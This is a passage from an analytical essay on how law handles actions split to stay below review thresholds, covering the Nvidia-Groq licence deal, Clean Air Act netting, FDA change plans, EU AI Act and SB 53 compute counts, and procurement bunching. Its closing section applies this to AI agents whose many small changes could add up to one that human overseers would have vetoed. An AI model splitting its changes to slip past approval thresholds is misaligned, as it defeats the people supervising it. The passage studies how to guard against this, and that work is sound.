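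HSF Kramer puts the price at $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts it at $17 billion. Neither explains the difference, which may depend on whether the total includes payments connected with the staff who moved. Either sum is more than a hundred times the notification threshold, so the discrepancy doesn't affect whether the parties had to notify.

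The parties did not file a notification, because the FTC's notification office has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the act, whatever it costs. Hiring people is not an acquisition either. Nvidia could therefore spend billions without acquiring anything the act covers.

In March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, asking whether the company had chosen this form to avoid antitrust scrutiny. They argued that the licence is non-exclusive only in name. Other companies may still buy one, but it is worth much less to them now that the engineers who would have improved the technology work for Nvidia.

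HSF Kramer replies that the deal has none of the features of the earlier avoidance cases. Nobody held anything on Nvidia's behalf, no ownership was due to change hands after a review, and there were no smaller purchases to combine. The firm cites Learned Hand's remark that nobody has to arrange their affairs to pay the most tax, and says that companies likewise need not arrange a deal to make it notifiable. It accepts that a licence may be exclusive in substance, for example if the licensor shuts down after granting it.

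This is a good defence of Nvidia under the rule as the authorities have enforced it so far, but the rule covers any device, not only the kinds earlier defendants used. Much depends on whether Groq can still develop new chips and sell useful licences to Nvidia's competitors. If it can, the deal's substance matched its form. If it can't, the government could argue that Nvidia bought the chip business and left the rest behind. Even then, the government would have to explain why the parties should have notified a type of deal that the FTC's own office had told people was not notifiable. In *Anzalone*, the judges freed a man who had split his purchases of cheques, because the government had not stated the duty in plain language. A court might be equally reluctant to hold the parties liable here.

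The Justice Department opened an investigation soon after the deal and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to a September 2026 *New York Times* report summarised by Reuters. Nvidia responded that the Groq story showed the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, points out that this defends the deal's result but does not explain why the companies chose its structure. She reports that the government could seek fines but is unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal.

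Two former Groq shareholders have also sued its directors in Delaware. According to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*, they allege that the directors handed over the company's technology and engineers without a shareholder vote or a proper attempt to get the best price. If they are right, the form of the deal also avoided review by the company's shareholders.

### A form that the threshold does not measure

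The Groq deal differs from the others because adding its parts together does not help. Let m(s) be the size of step s as the law measures it. The running total is then:

m(s₁) + m(s₂) + … + m(sₙ)

When a purchase has been split, this sum gives its full size, as with the $60 million for the hardware stores. In the Groq deal, the licence and the hiring each count as zero, so the total is zero however much Nvidia paid. Lowering the threshold or lengthening the look-back period would make no difference. A link test would show that the licence and the hiring belong together, which nobody disputes, but the combined deal would still count as zero unless the law recognised the combination as an asset.

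Canon split its purchase into steps and also used forms that the threshold did not measure, a non-voting share and options. But Canon needed the votes in the end, so it had to take a later step that the law did measure, and officials could argue that this step had really happened in March. Nvidia may never need to buy Groq's shares. Without such a step, officials have to claim that the form of the deal is itself false, which is harder to prove than that several steps are one.

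The more direct solution is to change what the law measures. HSF Kramer notes that the FTC did this in 2013 for certain drug licences that it had previously regarded as non-exclusive, and that it could amend the rules again. But companies routinely sign non-exclusive licences for software and patents, and few of these harm competition, so counting every large licence would produce many pointless filings. A narrower rule could count a licence only if most of the licensor's key staff move to the buyer as part of the same deal, but companies might then split the deal by delaying the hiring or spreading it out.

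The FTC has not yet decided how to address these deals. In January 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said no single rule could define when they need notification, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry*. In June he told MLex (2026) that the FTC had asked for public comment on the deals and was studying whether its existing powers were enough. He also said the agency had become better at detecting them before they close.

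## Successive changes to something already approved

When a company changes something an authority has already approved, such as a factory, a medical device or an AI model, the size of each change depends on the baseline, whereas each purchase in a staged share acquisition has its own price. Officials can compare the new version with the one just before it or with the last one that somebody fully reviewed. This choice can determine whether anyone ever reviews the factory, device or model again.

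### Ten changes of 3%

Suppose the owner of an approved machine may change it without review if its output rises by less than 10%. The owner makes ten changes, and each raises output by 3%. If officials compare every version with its predecessor, each change is 3% and none needs a review. The increases compound, however, so the final machine produces 34% more than the original:

1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34

If officials compare each version with the last one they reviewed, three changes bring the increase to 9.3% and the fourth brings it to 12.6%, so the fourth needs a review. If they approve it, they measure later changes from that version. If officials always compare with the original machine, every change from the fourth onward needs a review.

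| Baseline | Changes that need a review |
|---|---|
| The version just before | None |
| The last version reviewed | The fourth and eighth |
| The original version | The fourth to the tenth |

The last reviewed version is usually the best of these baselines. Always comparing with the original wastes effort, because the fifth machine is only 3% different from one the reviewer has just approved. But a reviewer who considers increases of 12.6% at a time can still drift. After two approvals the machine produces 27% more than the original, and nobody has asked whether that increase would have been acceptable in one step. Comparison with the last reviewed version can therefore determine when a review takes place, but the reviewer should look at the original too.

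### Changes to a factory under the Clean Air Act

American air-pollution law has dealt with this problem for almost fifty years. Under New Source Review, the owner of a large source of pollution needs a permit before building it or making a major modification. In areas that meet the national air-quality standards, the owner must install the best available pollution controls, show that the work won't cause a breach of those standards, and go through a public hearing. An owner who keeps each change small avoids these requirements, though a state may still require a simpler permit.

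The federal regulation, eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, sets the threshold separately for each pollutant. For nitrogen oxides it is an increase of 40 tons a year. The owner first calculates the increase from the project itself. If that is below 40 tons, the project is not a major modification. If it is 40 tons or more, the owner adds the other increases and decreases at the same plant, going back to five years before construction begins. This second calculation is known as netting. If p is the project's own increase and c is the net total of the other changes, the owner needs a major permit only when:

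p ≥ 40 and p + c ≥ 40

Because both conditions must hold, the five-year total can exempt a large project from needing a major permit, but it cannot make a small project need one. A plant that carries out five unrelated projects in five years, each adding 30 tons, will emit 150 tons more without needing a major permit. In merger law, by contrast, a small purchase can require notification because of the shares the buyer already holds.

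The baseline for existing equipment is also generous. The owner of an ordinary factory compares its projected emissions with its average over 24 consecutive months of the owner's choice from the past ten years. For power plants, the window is five years. Suppose a cement works emitted 600 tons of nitrogen oxides a year eight years ago and emits 560 now. A project that raises emissions to 635 tons counts as an increase of 35, although it is 75 tons more than the works emits today. The owner has to leave out past emissions that would break current limits. A long window is partly justified because output varies with the economy, and a factory measured just after a recession would seem to be growing when it was only recovering.

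### When two changes are "substantially related"

The five-year total does not catch small projects, so it matters what counts as one project. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) combines changes that are "substantially related". It announced this test in 2009, suspended it almost at once after an environmental group objected, and proposed to revoke it in 2010. *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018) finally put the test into effect.

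Changes are likely to be substantially related if the company planned them together and made them to connected equipment at about the same time. They should have a technical or economic link. This test goes further than independent utility because it can combine two changes that would each work alone, if one would bring much less benefit without the other. The oversized compressors on the northwestern gas pipeline might have met it, since much of their extra power was useless until the expansion.

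Changes do not count as one project merely because they happen at the same time or serve the plant's general purpose. EPA came close to the opposite view in a 1993 memorandum about a 3M research site in Minnesota. It wrote that officials could not presume the site's research projects were independent, even if 3M had conceived and funded each one separately, because the site existed to support research. Officials were to look at the overall amount of research expected there. EPA later worried that people could read this to mean that any two investments at a plant were related because both were meant to make a profit. That worry is reasonable, but the present test cannot catch five unrelated projects of 30 tons each, as the 1993 approach could have.

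EPA also presumes that changes three or more years apart are not substantially related, because work that far apart usually belongs to different plans and budgets. It dates each change from when an authority approved it or, if no permit was needed, from the start of construction. Evidence that a company intended to upgrade its plant in phases can defeat the presumption, so waiting three years is less safe than waiting out the 180 days for assets in merger law. EPA does not presume that changes within three years are substantially related.

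EPA supported the three-year period partly by citing a comment that electricity companies schedule major turbine shutdowns every four or five years. But on that schedule, a company could split a single job by upgrading half a turbine in one shutdown and half in the next, and the presumption would favour treating the halves as separate. Officials would need to find the company's plan to show that they were one job.

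### Three changes and a threshold of 40 tons

Until 2018, EPA's policy was to count only increases in emissions when it measured a project. It then began counting decreases too, and made this a formal rule in 2020. Environmental groups sued, and on 28 July 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the rule. The opinion, *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (on FindLaw), includes an example of how an owner might exploit the rule. One change at a plant adds 30 tons of a pollutant, another adds 60 and a third removes 25. The threshold is 40 tons, as it is for nitrogen oxides.

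The plant will emit 65 tons more (30 + 60 − 25) regardless of how the owner groups the changes. The table is for a case in which all three changes fall within the five-year period and the owner makes no others.

| How the owner groups the changes | Increase from each project | Major permit? |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate projects | 30, 60 and −25 | Yes, because 60 is over the threshold and the net total is 65 |
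| The second and third together | 30 and 35 | No |
| All three together | 65 | Yes |

The owner avoids the permit by combining two changes and keeping the third separate. A rule that only prevents splitting would not stop this, because the owner relies on combining an increase with a decrease that may be unrelated to it. Wherever reductions can offset increases, officials have to check both that the parts of a project belong together and that none is missing.

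The environmental groups argued that nothing binding stops owners from joining unrelated changes, because the "substantially related" test is only EPA's interpretation. EPA had proposed making the test a binding rule but withdrew the proposal in 2025. The judges agreed that the test is not binding but called it "far from toothless". Owners must still comply with the regulation's definition of a project, and EPA can take enforcement action against those who don't. The court also accepted EPA's statement that it had not seen such abuses in past permits. This is fairly weak evidence, since owners had much less to gain from adding a decrease to a project before EPA began to count decreases at this stage.

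The case also raised a problem of timing. The Tennessee Valley Authority was building two gas turbines at its Cumberland coal plant without a major permit, relying on its plan to close coal units later. Until those units closed, the old and new units could run together, and the plant would pollute more. The court said that relying on a decrease far in the future might be unlawful in a particular case, but it left the question open because the groups had challenged the rule as a whole.

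There is a good argument for counting decreases. An owner who replaces a coal boiler with a cleaner gas one has made a single change, and it would be odd to count the new boiler's emissions without subtracting the old one's. The consulting firm ALL4 gives a similar example and notes that owners can count decreases this way where state rules allow it. States issue most of these permits and may interpret "project" differently, so the same changes may need a major permit in one state but not another.

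The regulation also requires owners to keep detailed records for some projects that need no major permit. This applies when a project's expected increase is at least half the permit threshold, or 20 tons for nitrogen oxides. An inspector who later suspects splitting can use the records to add up the increases.

None of the permitting rules that ALL4 lists on EPA's 2026 agenda would change how the agency combines projects or nets their emissions. One, which EPA (2026) proposed in May, would let companies build parts that emit nothing, such as cement pads and piping, before they have a permit. A company that has already paid for those parts has a stronger case for finishing the plant, much as finishing the road in *Thomas v. Peterson* would have strengthened the case for the timber sales.

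### The version of a medical device last cleared

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges changes to a medical device against the last version it reviewed. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale (the predicate). Afterwards, the manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in what the device is for.

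In its 2017 guidance on such changes, FDA tells manufacturers to compare the new version with the last one it cleared, and to consider the combined effect of all changes since then. A manufacturer therefore can't justify this month's version by showing that it hardly differs from last month's. But "significantly" has no numerical definition, and the manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change meets it. If the manufacturer decides that a change is too small for a new submission, it documents the change in its own files, and FDA may not learn of it until an inspection.

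The predicate system also has a moving baseline. A manufacturer can show that a new device is equivalent to one cleared three years ago, which was equivalent to an older one, and so on through many generations. Unlike with the ten changes of 3%, FDA reviews every step, but it compares each device mainly with its predecessor, so the latest device may have little in common with the first.

### Changes approved in advance

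This system suits a device that changes rarely. A manufacturer may want to retrain AI software on new data every few months, and each retraining could be significant enough to need its own submission. In December 2022 Congress gave FDA the power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The plan can include changes that the software makes automatically.

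FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts:

- A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, and of how the device should perform after them.
- A protocol for making and testing them. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the way updates reach users, and it fixes in advance the results that a new version must achieve.
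- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the tests will control the risks.

FDA replaced this guidance in August 2025 with a version that keeps the same three parts (FDA, 2025). *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that FDA expects a plan to contain only a limited number of modifications and has to be satisfied about each one before it authorises the plan. A manufacturer therefore can't use a plan as a general licence to improve its product.

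A significant change falls outside the plan, and will probably need a new submission, if the plan does not describe it or if the manufacturer makes it without following the protocol. Suppose the plan allows retraining on images from a new type of scanner, and the retrained software fails one of the agreed tests. The manufacturer cannot release that version under the plan, even though the plan mentions the change. If it did, FDA could treat the device as illegal to sell and have it seized. A manufacturer generally has to go back to FDA to alter the plan itself as well.

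A plan can control drift without a running total, but only if its tests have a fixed baseline. Suppose software finds 92% of the tumours in a set of test scans. If the protocol requires every version to find at least 90%, even a hundred updates cannot take the software below 90% on that test. If the protocol instead lets each version do up to one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could each pass and together reduce the figure to 82%. Even a fixed test loses some of its value with repeated use, because a manufacturer that keeps choosing the versions that score well on the same scans will gradually fit the software to them.

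Congress also required that, when another manufacturer uses a device with one of these plans as a predicate, FDA compare the new device with the version it cleared before any changes under the plan. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### Substantial modification in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to what it calls high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The provider must assess whether a system meets the act's requirements before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

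This definition has no percentage and no rule for adding changes together. It can still cover a series of small changes, because compliance depends on fixed requirements, including accuracy and human oversight, and not on a comparison with the previous version. If ten small updates make a system too inaccurate, the update that takes it below the required level affects compliance, however small it is. But the provider will notice only if it tests the whole system after each update, and it has little reason to do that if it considers every update trivial.

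For systems that keep learning after release, the act also exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation. This resembles an FDA plan, except that FDA reviews the plan, whereas the providers of most high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, so often no outsider has agreed to the list of permitted changes.

These duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The start date matters for the baseline because the act generally exempts any high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin, unless its design later changes significantly. If regulators compare each version only with the one before, the owner of an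 old system can keep the exemption by changing the system a little at a time.

### Adding up training compute

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules, which began to apply in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A model is presumed to belong to the most strictly regulated class once its cumulative training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, later training by the same company counts toward the same model's total, so a company cannot restart the count by renaming an updated model.

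Under the guidelines, a different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Its duties then cover only what it changed. Suppose the original took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another company trains it further in three rounds of 2 × 10²⁴. Each round is about 22% of the original, which is below the threshold, but two rounds together are about 44%, which is above it. The criterion refers to the compute used for "the modification", which leaves room to argue that each round is separate. If the company also counted its earlier rounds as part of the original, the figure for the third round would fall to about 15%. The Commission could close both gaps by stating that it adds up all of a company's training and compares the total with the compute used for the model the company first received.

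California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is clearer on this point. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a developer trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and then adds two rounds of 2 × 10²⁵, the total is:

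7 × 10²⁵ + 2 × 10²⁵ + 2 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶

The second round takes the model over the threshold. There is no look-back period, and nothing a developer does later can reduce the total.

Compute is easy to add up but an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed. A developer can make a model much more capable, or remove its safeguards, with a small amount of further training. Giving it new tools or more time to reason before it answers uses no training compute, so these changes count as zero in the running total, as Nvidia's licence from Groq did under the merger rules. The total also doesn't show whether a model already over the threshold has changed enough to need new tests.

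### When developers have to test again

SB 53 leaves that question largely to the developers. They must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law does not define "substantially modified", but these larger developers must also publish, in a safety framework, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

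The developer therefore chooses both the threshold and the baseline. A framework that compared each update with the one before might never require a new report, as with the ten changes of 3%. A framework that compared each update with the last fully tested version would eventually require one if the model kept improving. The baseline is worth checking first in any of these frameworks, because a strict-sounding threshold achieves little if the baseline moves with every update.

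The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to update their risk report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computation at the time of use. A count of training compute misses changes like these. For their most capable models, developers also agree, with some exceptions, to provide an updated report at least every six months. A review at fixed intervals does not depend on anyone noticing that small changes have added up, although a model that improves quickly can change a great deal in six months.

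## The legal tests compared on the same sequences of steps

Cases in environmental, tax, cash and merger law turn on such different facts that it is hard to tell whether a result came from the legal test or from the facts. Applying every test to the same steps makes them easier to compare. Suppose the threshold is 40, and consider four sequences:

- An owner who wants 100 units of something takes steps of 35, 35 and 30, a week apart, to escape review.
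- A trader takes a step of 35 every week, because that is how much the business brings in.
- Seven factories with seven owners each discharge 15 units of waste into the same river.
- A manager takes a step of 10 every week and decides on each one only after seeing how the last turned out. After ten weeks the steps add up to 100.

Assume that a total of 100 does serious harm, except in the trader's case, where any number of steps is harmless. Officials should then review every sequence except the trader's. Assume also that the running total counts each actor's own steps over the past 30 days.

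| Sequence | Running total | Link tests | Purpose test | Cumulative effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner with a divided plan | Catches it at the second step | Catch it if the steps need each other | Catches it if officials can prove the purpose | Catches it at the third step |
| Honest trader | Wrongly catches it | Clear it | Clears it, unless officials infer a purpose from the pattern | Clears it |
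| Seven factories | Misses it | Miss it | Misses it | Catches it at the seventh factory |
| Manager who decides step by step | Catches it at the fourth step | Miss it, unless the steps depend on one another | Misses it | Catches it at the tenth step |

The cumulative-effects test gives the right result for all four sequences, but it takes the most work to apply. Someone has to look at every step, however small, and know how much harm the total will do, and thresholds exist largely to avoid that work. The test also identifies the problem late, because the manager has already taken nine steps before the tenth does any harm.

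The other three tests miss the factories because each requires the steps to share something, such as an owner, a use or a motive, and the factories share only the river. Officials could keep a running total for the river instead of for each owner, but that amounts to a cap on waste.

### Dividing a bridge and dividing money

Whether a link test detects a divided plan depends on what the owner divides. The publisher's description of Fennell's book says that "half a bridge is of no use at all," so someone who builds a bridge in two halves can't claim that the first half has independent utility. In a similar case, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Divide and conquer* (2020), a Spanish air base in Zaragoza had €49,000 for kitchen supplies in 2018, when purchases of goods above €15,000 needed an open tender, and the authorities split up the order. A court that asked whether part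 of a kitchen was useful without the rest would probably have treated the split order as a single purchase.

Money has no such natural unit. A deposit of $9,000 is worth making whether or not three more follow, so if someone split $36,000 into four deposits, each would pass the independent utility test. The end-result test from tax law would treat the four deposits as one because the depositor meant to bank the whole sum from the start, but officials would have to prove intent, as they do under the ban on structuring.

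### Why the honest trader gets caught

The owner's first two steps and the trader's are identical (35, then 35 a week later), so no look-back period can separate them. A 30-day period catches both, and a five-day period catches neither. With the 30-day period, officials would have to review the trader every week from the second week on. Each review would prevent nothing and would cost 1,175, based on the earlier figures of 1,000 plus 5 per unit.

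The purpose test should clear the trader, who has no wish to avoid anything. It goes wrong when officials treat the pattern as proof of the purpose, as IRS agents often did in cash seizures. It is tempting to think that many slightly suspicious deposits must add up to strong evidence. Porat and Posner (2012), in *Aggregation and Law*, point out that courts usually refuse to add up weak claims in this way. A plaintiff with two independent claims, each with a 0.4 probability of being valid, will usually lose, although the probability that at least one of them is valid is:

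1 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.64

This refusal can be unfair to the plaintiff, but it would protect the trader. Suppose an official thinks each of four deposits is 40% likely to be an attempt at evasion. If the deposits were independent, the probability that at least one was an attempt would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. But they are not independent, because one innocent explanation covers all four. If Monday's deposit was $9,000 because the restaurant took in $9,000, Tuesday's probably was too, so four such deposits are hardly more suspicious than one.

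### What a cluster below the threshold proves

A pattern across thousands of people might prove more than one person's pattern does. Economists use the term "bunching" for an excess of actions just below a threshold, or just above it when that side is more favorable. The method of studying it began in tax research, according to Kleven's review of the field, *Bunching* (2016). It works best where crossing a threshold changes incentives abruptly, as when crossing it triggers a duty to undergo review.

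To measure bunching, researchers sort actions by size into narrow bins and count the actions in each. They fit a smooth curve to the bins well away from the threshold, then extend it across the bins nearby to estimate how many actions those would have held if there had been no threshold. If n is the number of actions in a bin and c is the number the curve predicts, the excess is the sum over the bins just below the threshold:

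(n₁ − c₁) + (n₂ − c₂) + …

In the Colombian study of public contracts, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño grouped purchases by value into bins 1% of the threshold wide and fitted the curve without the bins from 5% below the threshold to 4% above it. They found about seven times as many purchases in the last 5% below the small-purchase limit as the curve predicts. The excess of 49,631 purchases makes up 86% of all purchases in that range.

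Buyers also like round numbers, which alone could produce a spike. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the calculation with each limit placed where it had been a year earlier, and found no excess there. They also checked consulting contracts, which must go through the same kind of contest at any price above the small-purchase limit. These showed no cluster below the higher threshold, above which other contracts need an open tender. Both checks are good evidence that the thresholds caused the clusters.

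They are not evidence that buyers split anything, because a buyer can also get below a threshold by lowering the price. The Spanish non-profit Civio (2020) found that the national heritage agency had paid a firm €17,999.99 a year in 2017 and 2018 to run the ornamental fountains at a palace near Segovia. After the limit for such contracts fell, the price of the same contract fell to €14,900. The agency did not divide the year's work, although buying a permanent service one year at a time may also be a form of splitting.

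Researchers try to tell price shaving from splitting by looking above the threshold. If buyers only shave prices, each extra purchase just below the limit should match a missing one not far above it. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño looked for missing purchases up to one and a half times the limit. They could account for only 31% of the excess at the small-purchase limit, but 80% at the higher threshold for open tenders. The rest of the excess at the small-purchase limit must have come from elsewhere, such as larger purchases that buyers split or purchases that would otherwise have gone through a different procedure.

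In an earlier paper on Colombia, *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (2025), Ivars and Olave Cruz reach almost the opposite result. They conclude that shaving is the main method at the lower limit and that splitting seems to be the main one at the higher. They studied only national bodies, whereas the later paper includes local governments, but this does not explain the disagreement. For national bodies alone, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that the gap accounted for 44% of the excess at the lower limit and 74% at the higher.

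Even if the number of extra purchases just below a threshold exactly matched the number missing above it, buyers could still be splitting orders. Suppose the threshold is 40 and a buyer needs something that costs 56. If the buyer gets the price down to 39, one purchase disappears at 56 and one appears at 39. If the buyer instead splits the order into 39 and 17, the same changes appear at 56 and 39, and the purchase of 17 is hard to notice among the other small purchases. Purchases can also go missing above a threshold without a cluster forming below it. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) found that the additional rules above a threshold in American federal contracting discouraged some purchases altogether.

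Bunching is therefore most useful for deciding where to look for splitting. Showing that a purchase was split requires finding its parts, as the Colombian researchers tried to do by searching for related purchases by the same public body. A finding about thousands of buyers is also weak evidence about any one of them. The 86% is the share of purchases that are just below the limit because the limit exists, and it includes purchases by buyers who lawfully ordered less.

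### The manager who never had a plan

The manager who decides step by step escapes every test that depends on what someone intended or promised. Purpose tests are not met because the manager wasn't trying to avoid review and never had in mind a total large enough to need one. The binding-commitment test from tax law is not met because nothing in the first week obliged the manager to take another step in the second. The end-result test requires a result intended from the outset, and the manager did not know the result until the tenth week. The interdependence test is not met either if each step was worth taking on its own. The court in *Delaware Riverkeeper* did not require a plan, but the projects in that case made up one continuous pipeline.

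Under a running total, the manager's steps trigger a review in the fourth week, when they reach 40, but only because they come quickly. If the manager took one step a fortnight, no 30-day period would contain more than 30 units, and the steps could reach 100 without a review.

A case invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn suggests that a person who thinks carefully about every step can still need a reviewer. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990), a man wears a device that sends an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the difference between one setting and the next is too small to feel. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it back.

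Each week the man has the same good reason to turn the dial, since he will be $10,000 richer and feel no worse. So he prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000. But at setting 1,000 he is in such pain that he would gladly return all $10 million to have the device off. He has made a thousand choices that each seemed reasonable and ended up with a result he would never have chosen. He had full information throughout, and nobody deceived him.

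Quinn answered that the man should choose a sensible stopping point at the start and keep to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, replies that this cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose the man never makes a plan, assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, and goes on to 1,000. He hasn't broken any plan, yet he has clearly made a mistake. The mistake is more than a failure to plan, because he would have avoided it if he had happened to stop in time without a plan.

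White proposes that the man may turn the dial only if doing so could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the start. In practice, this means comparing each new setting with all the earlier ones. Comparing it only with the one just before would be using what White calls a "shifting baseline". Neighbouring settings feel the same, so he may need to compare settings that are, say, 50 apart. If he prefers 300 to every lower setting in that series, but finds 350 worse than one of them, he should stop at 300.

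White's objection applies equally to the legal tests. A court that looks for a commitment or an intended result can explain what is wrong with a series of steps only if somebody planned it. White's own solution is closer to a running total with a fixed baseline, because it compares the person's present position with where they began, regardless of what anyone intended.

However, his rule applies only if the person could have foreseen the later choices well enough to plan for them, and if nothing relevant has since changed in a way they could not have expected. Quinn's man knows from the first week exactly what the next thousand choices will be. A manager who learns something new from every step may not know, and then no plan would have been reasonable in the first week. Reviewers can still ask whether they would have accepted the whole change in one step, even if they can't blame the manager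 for reaching it.

People watching the steps often don't object before they reach 100. The law professor Eugene Volokh gives one reason in a 2003 article that his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, later ran in parts. According to the part titled *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist*, a neighbour who fights hard over a small change looks a bit extreme to someone who sees no danger that it will lead to larger ones. People who want to avoid that impression have a reason to keep quiet. The same pressure could affect an official who has to justify stopping the manager over 10 units.

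### Precise rules and open standards

A running total is a precise rule, since anyone who knows the steps can work out the result in advance. Link tests and purpose tests are open standards, under which an official or a judge works out what the law requires of these particular facts. Legal scholars have long argued over which is better, and splitting is one of the problems that divides them. David Weisbach, a tax scholar at the University of Chicago, made an influential case against relying on precise rules alone in his 1999 article "Formalism in the Tax Law". In outline, the argument runs:

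1. Lawmakers have to write a precise rule before anyone acts, so they cannot foresee every arrangement it will apply to.
2. A rule simple enough to use will therefore treat some unusual arrangements wrongly.
3. People can read the rule before they act, and those with something to gain will choose the arrangements it gets wrong. What was unusual becomes common.
4. If lawmakers add a provision to stop this, the rule becomes longer, but it still has gaps, and people will look for the next one.
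5. It is harder to plan around a standard, because officials can apply it to an arrangement that nobody had thought of when the law was written.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is truer in some fields than in others. A depositor can split $36,000 with just a few trips to the bank, but a company would find it far harder to escape Europe's two-year rule on mergers. Where rearranging the steps is difficult, a precise rule can have gaps that hardly anyone uses. The fifth premise also needs some qualification, because courts may refuse to apply a vague standard against people who had no warning, as in the *Anzalone* case on split cheques.

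The case for precise rules starts from the drawbacks of standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while officials give a standard its content afterwards. Under a standard, people have to decide what to do before they know how an official will apply it, so some will pay for advice, some will give up harmless plans, and others will guess wrong. Officials also have to work out the answer in each case, whereas a rule would settle it once. People can learn more easily what a rule requires, so they are more likely to act as lawmakers intend.

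On this view, the choice depends heavily on how often a situation arises. Suppose it costs 500 to write a precise rule and 1 to apply it to each case, while a standard costs 50 to write and 10 to apply. If there are n cases, the rule is cheaper when:

500 + n < 50 + 10n

This is true if there are more than 50 cases. Banks handle millions of cash deposits, so checking them against a precise daily total takes far less work than investigating every customer's reasons. A takeover through a 49% partnership with two banks may happen only a few times in a decade, so writing a detailed rule for it in advance would be wasteful.

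Kaplow's argument is about the cost of deciding ordinary cases, and Weisbach's is about people who study the rule in order to avoid it. The law can follow both by using a precise rule for the many ordinary cases and adding a standard for the few people who plan around it. American merger law does this with its counting rules and Rule 801.90, and the law on cash does it with the daily total and the ban on structuring. The standard lets lawmakers keep the rule fairly simple, because they don't have to close every gap in advance.

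The purpose requirement keeps the added standard from making the precise rule useless. If officials could combine any steps they thought belonged together, no company could rely on the counting rules, and everyone would need advice again. With a purpose requirement, people who have never thought about the threshold can follow the counting rules and ignore the standard. The uncertainty falls mainly on people trying to get close to the threshold, though an honest trader whose takings happen to be near it may have to explain them.

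Spanish law once put a purpose test and a running total in the same paragraph. Civio's *Thousands of public contracts fail to comply with the law* (2020) quotes the provision, which covered small public contracts. Under the purpose test, the file for each contract had to justify that the buyer had not altered the contract's object to evade the general rules. Under the running total, it had to show that the same company had not received other small contracts that together exceeded the limit. Civio found thousands of contracts that appeared to break these rules. An outside organisation could check the running total from public records because it needed only a list of contracts and prices, but it could hardly have checked the buyers' purposes that way.

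The running total catches the owner's divided plan if the steps are close together, and the purpose test applies if the owner spreads them out to avoid the running total. Neither test catches the manager who takes 10 units a fortnight. A longer look-back period would, but it would also catch more traders who are acting honestly. The alternative is to measure the whole change from a fixed baseline at regular intervals, whether or not anyone has crossed a threshold.

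## Which premises of the legal doctrines hold for AI systems

Companies increasingly let AI systems change their software, budgets and internal rules. Most will want a person to approve the large changes but not the small ones, for the same reason that laws have thresholds. The case for borrowing the law's answers to splitting then goes like this:

1. People can veto any large change that an AI system proposes.
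2. Small changes take effect without review.
3. Enough small changes can add up to one that people would have vetoed.
4. Lawmakers and courts have faced this problem for decades and have found answers to it.
5. People who supervise AI systems should therefore adopt those answers.

The fourth step is the weak point because lawmakers designed their answers for people and companies. AI systems differ from both in ways that matter to some doctrines but not others.

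| What the law assumes | Where the law relies on it | Does it hold for AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever takes the steps has a purpose that officials can discover | The ban on structuring, Rule 801.90 | Unknown |
| Officials can tell whose steps they are | Daily cash totals, merger notification | Not for individual agents, but usually for the people they work for |
| The steps are few enough for someone to judge | Link tests, cumulative effects | No, though computers can still count them |
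| Someone planned the steps together | The end-result test in tax law | Often within one task, seldom across many |
| The steps have sizes that add up | Running totals | Yes for money, mostly not for software and rules |

### Whether an AI agent can act in order to evade

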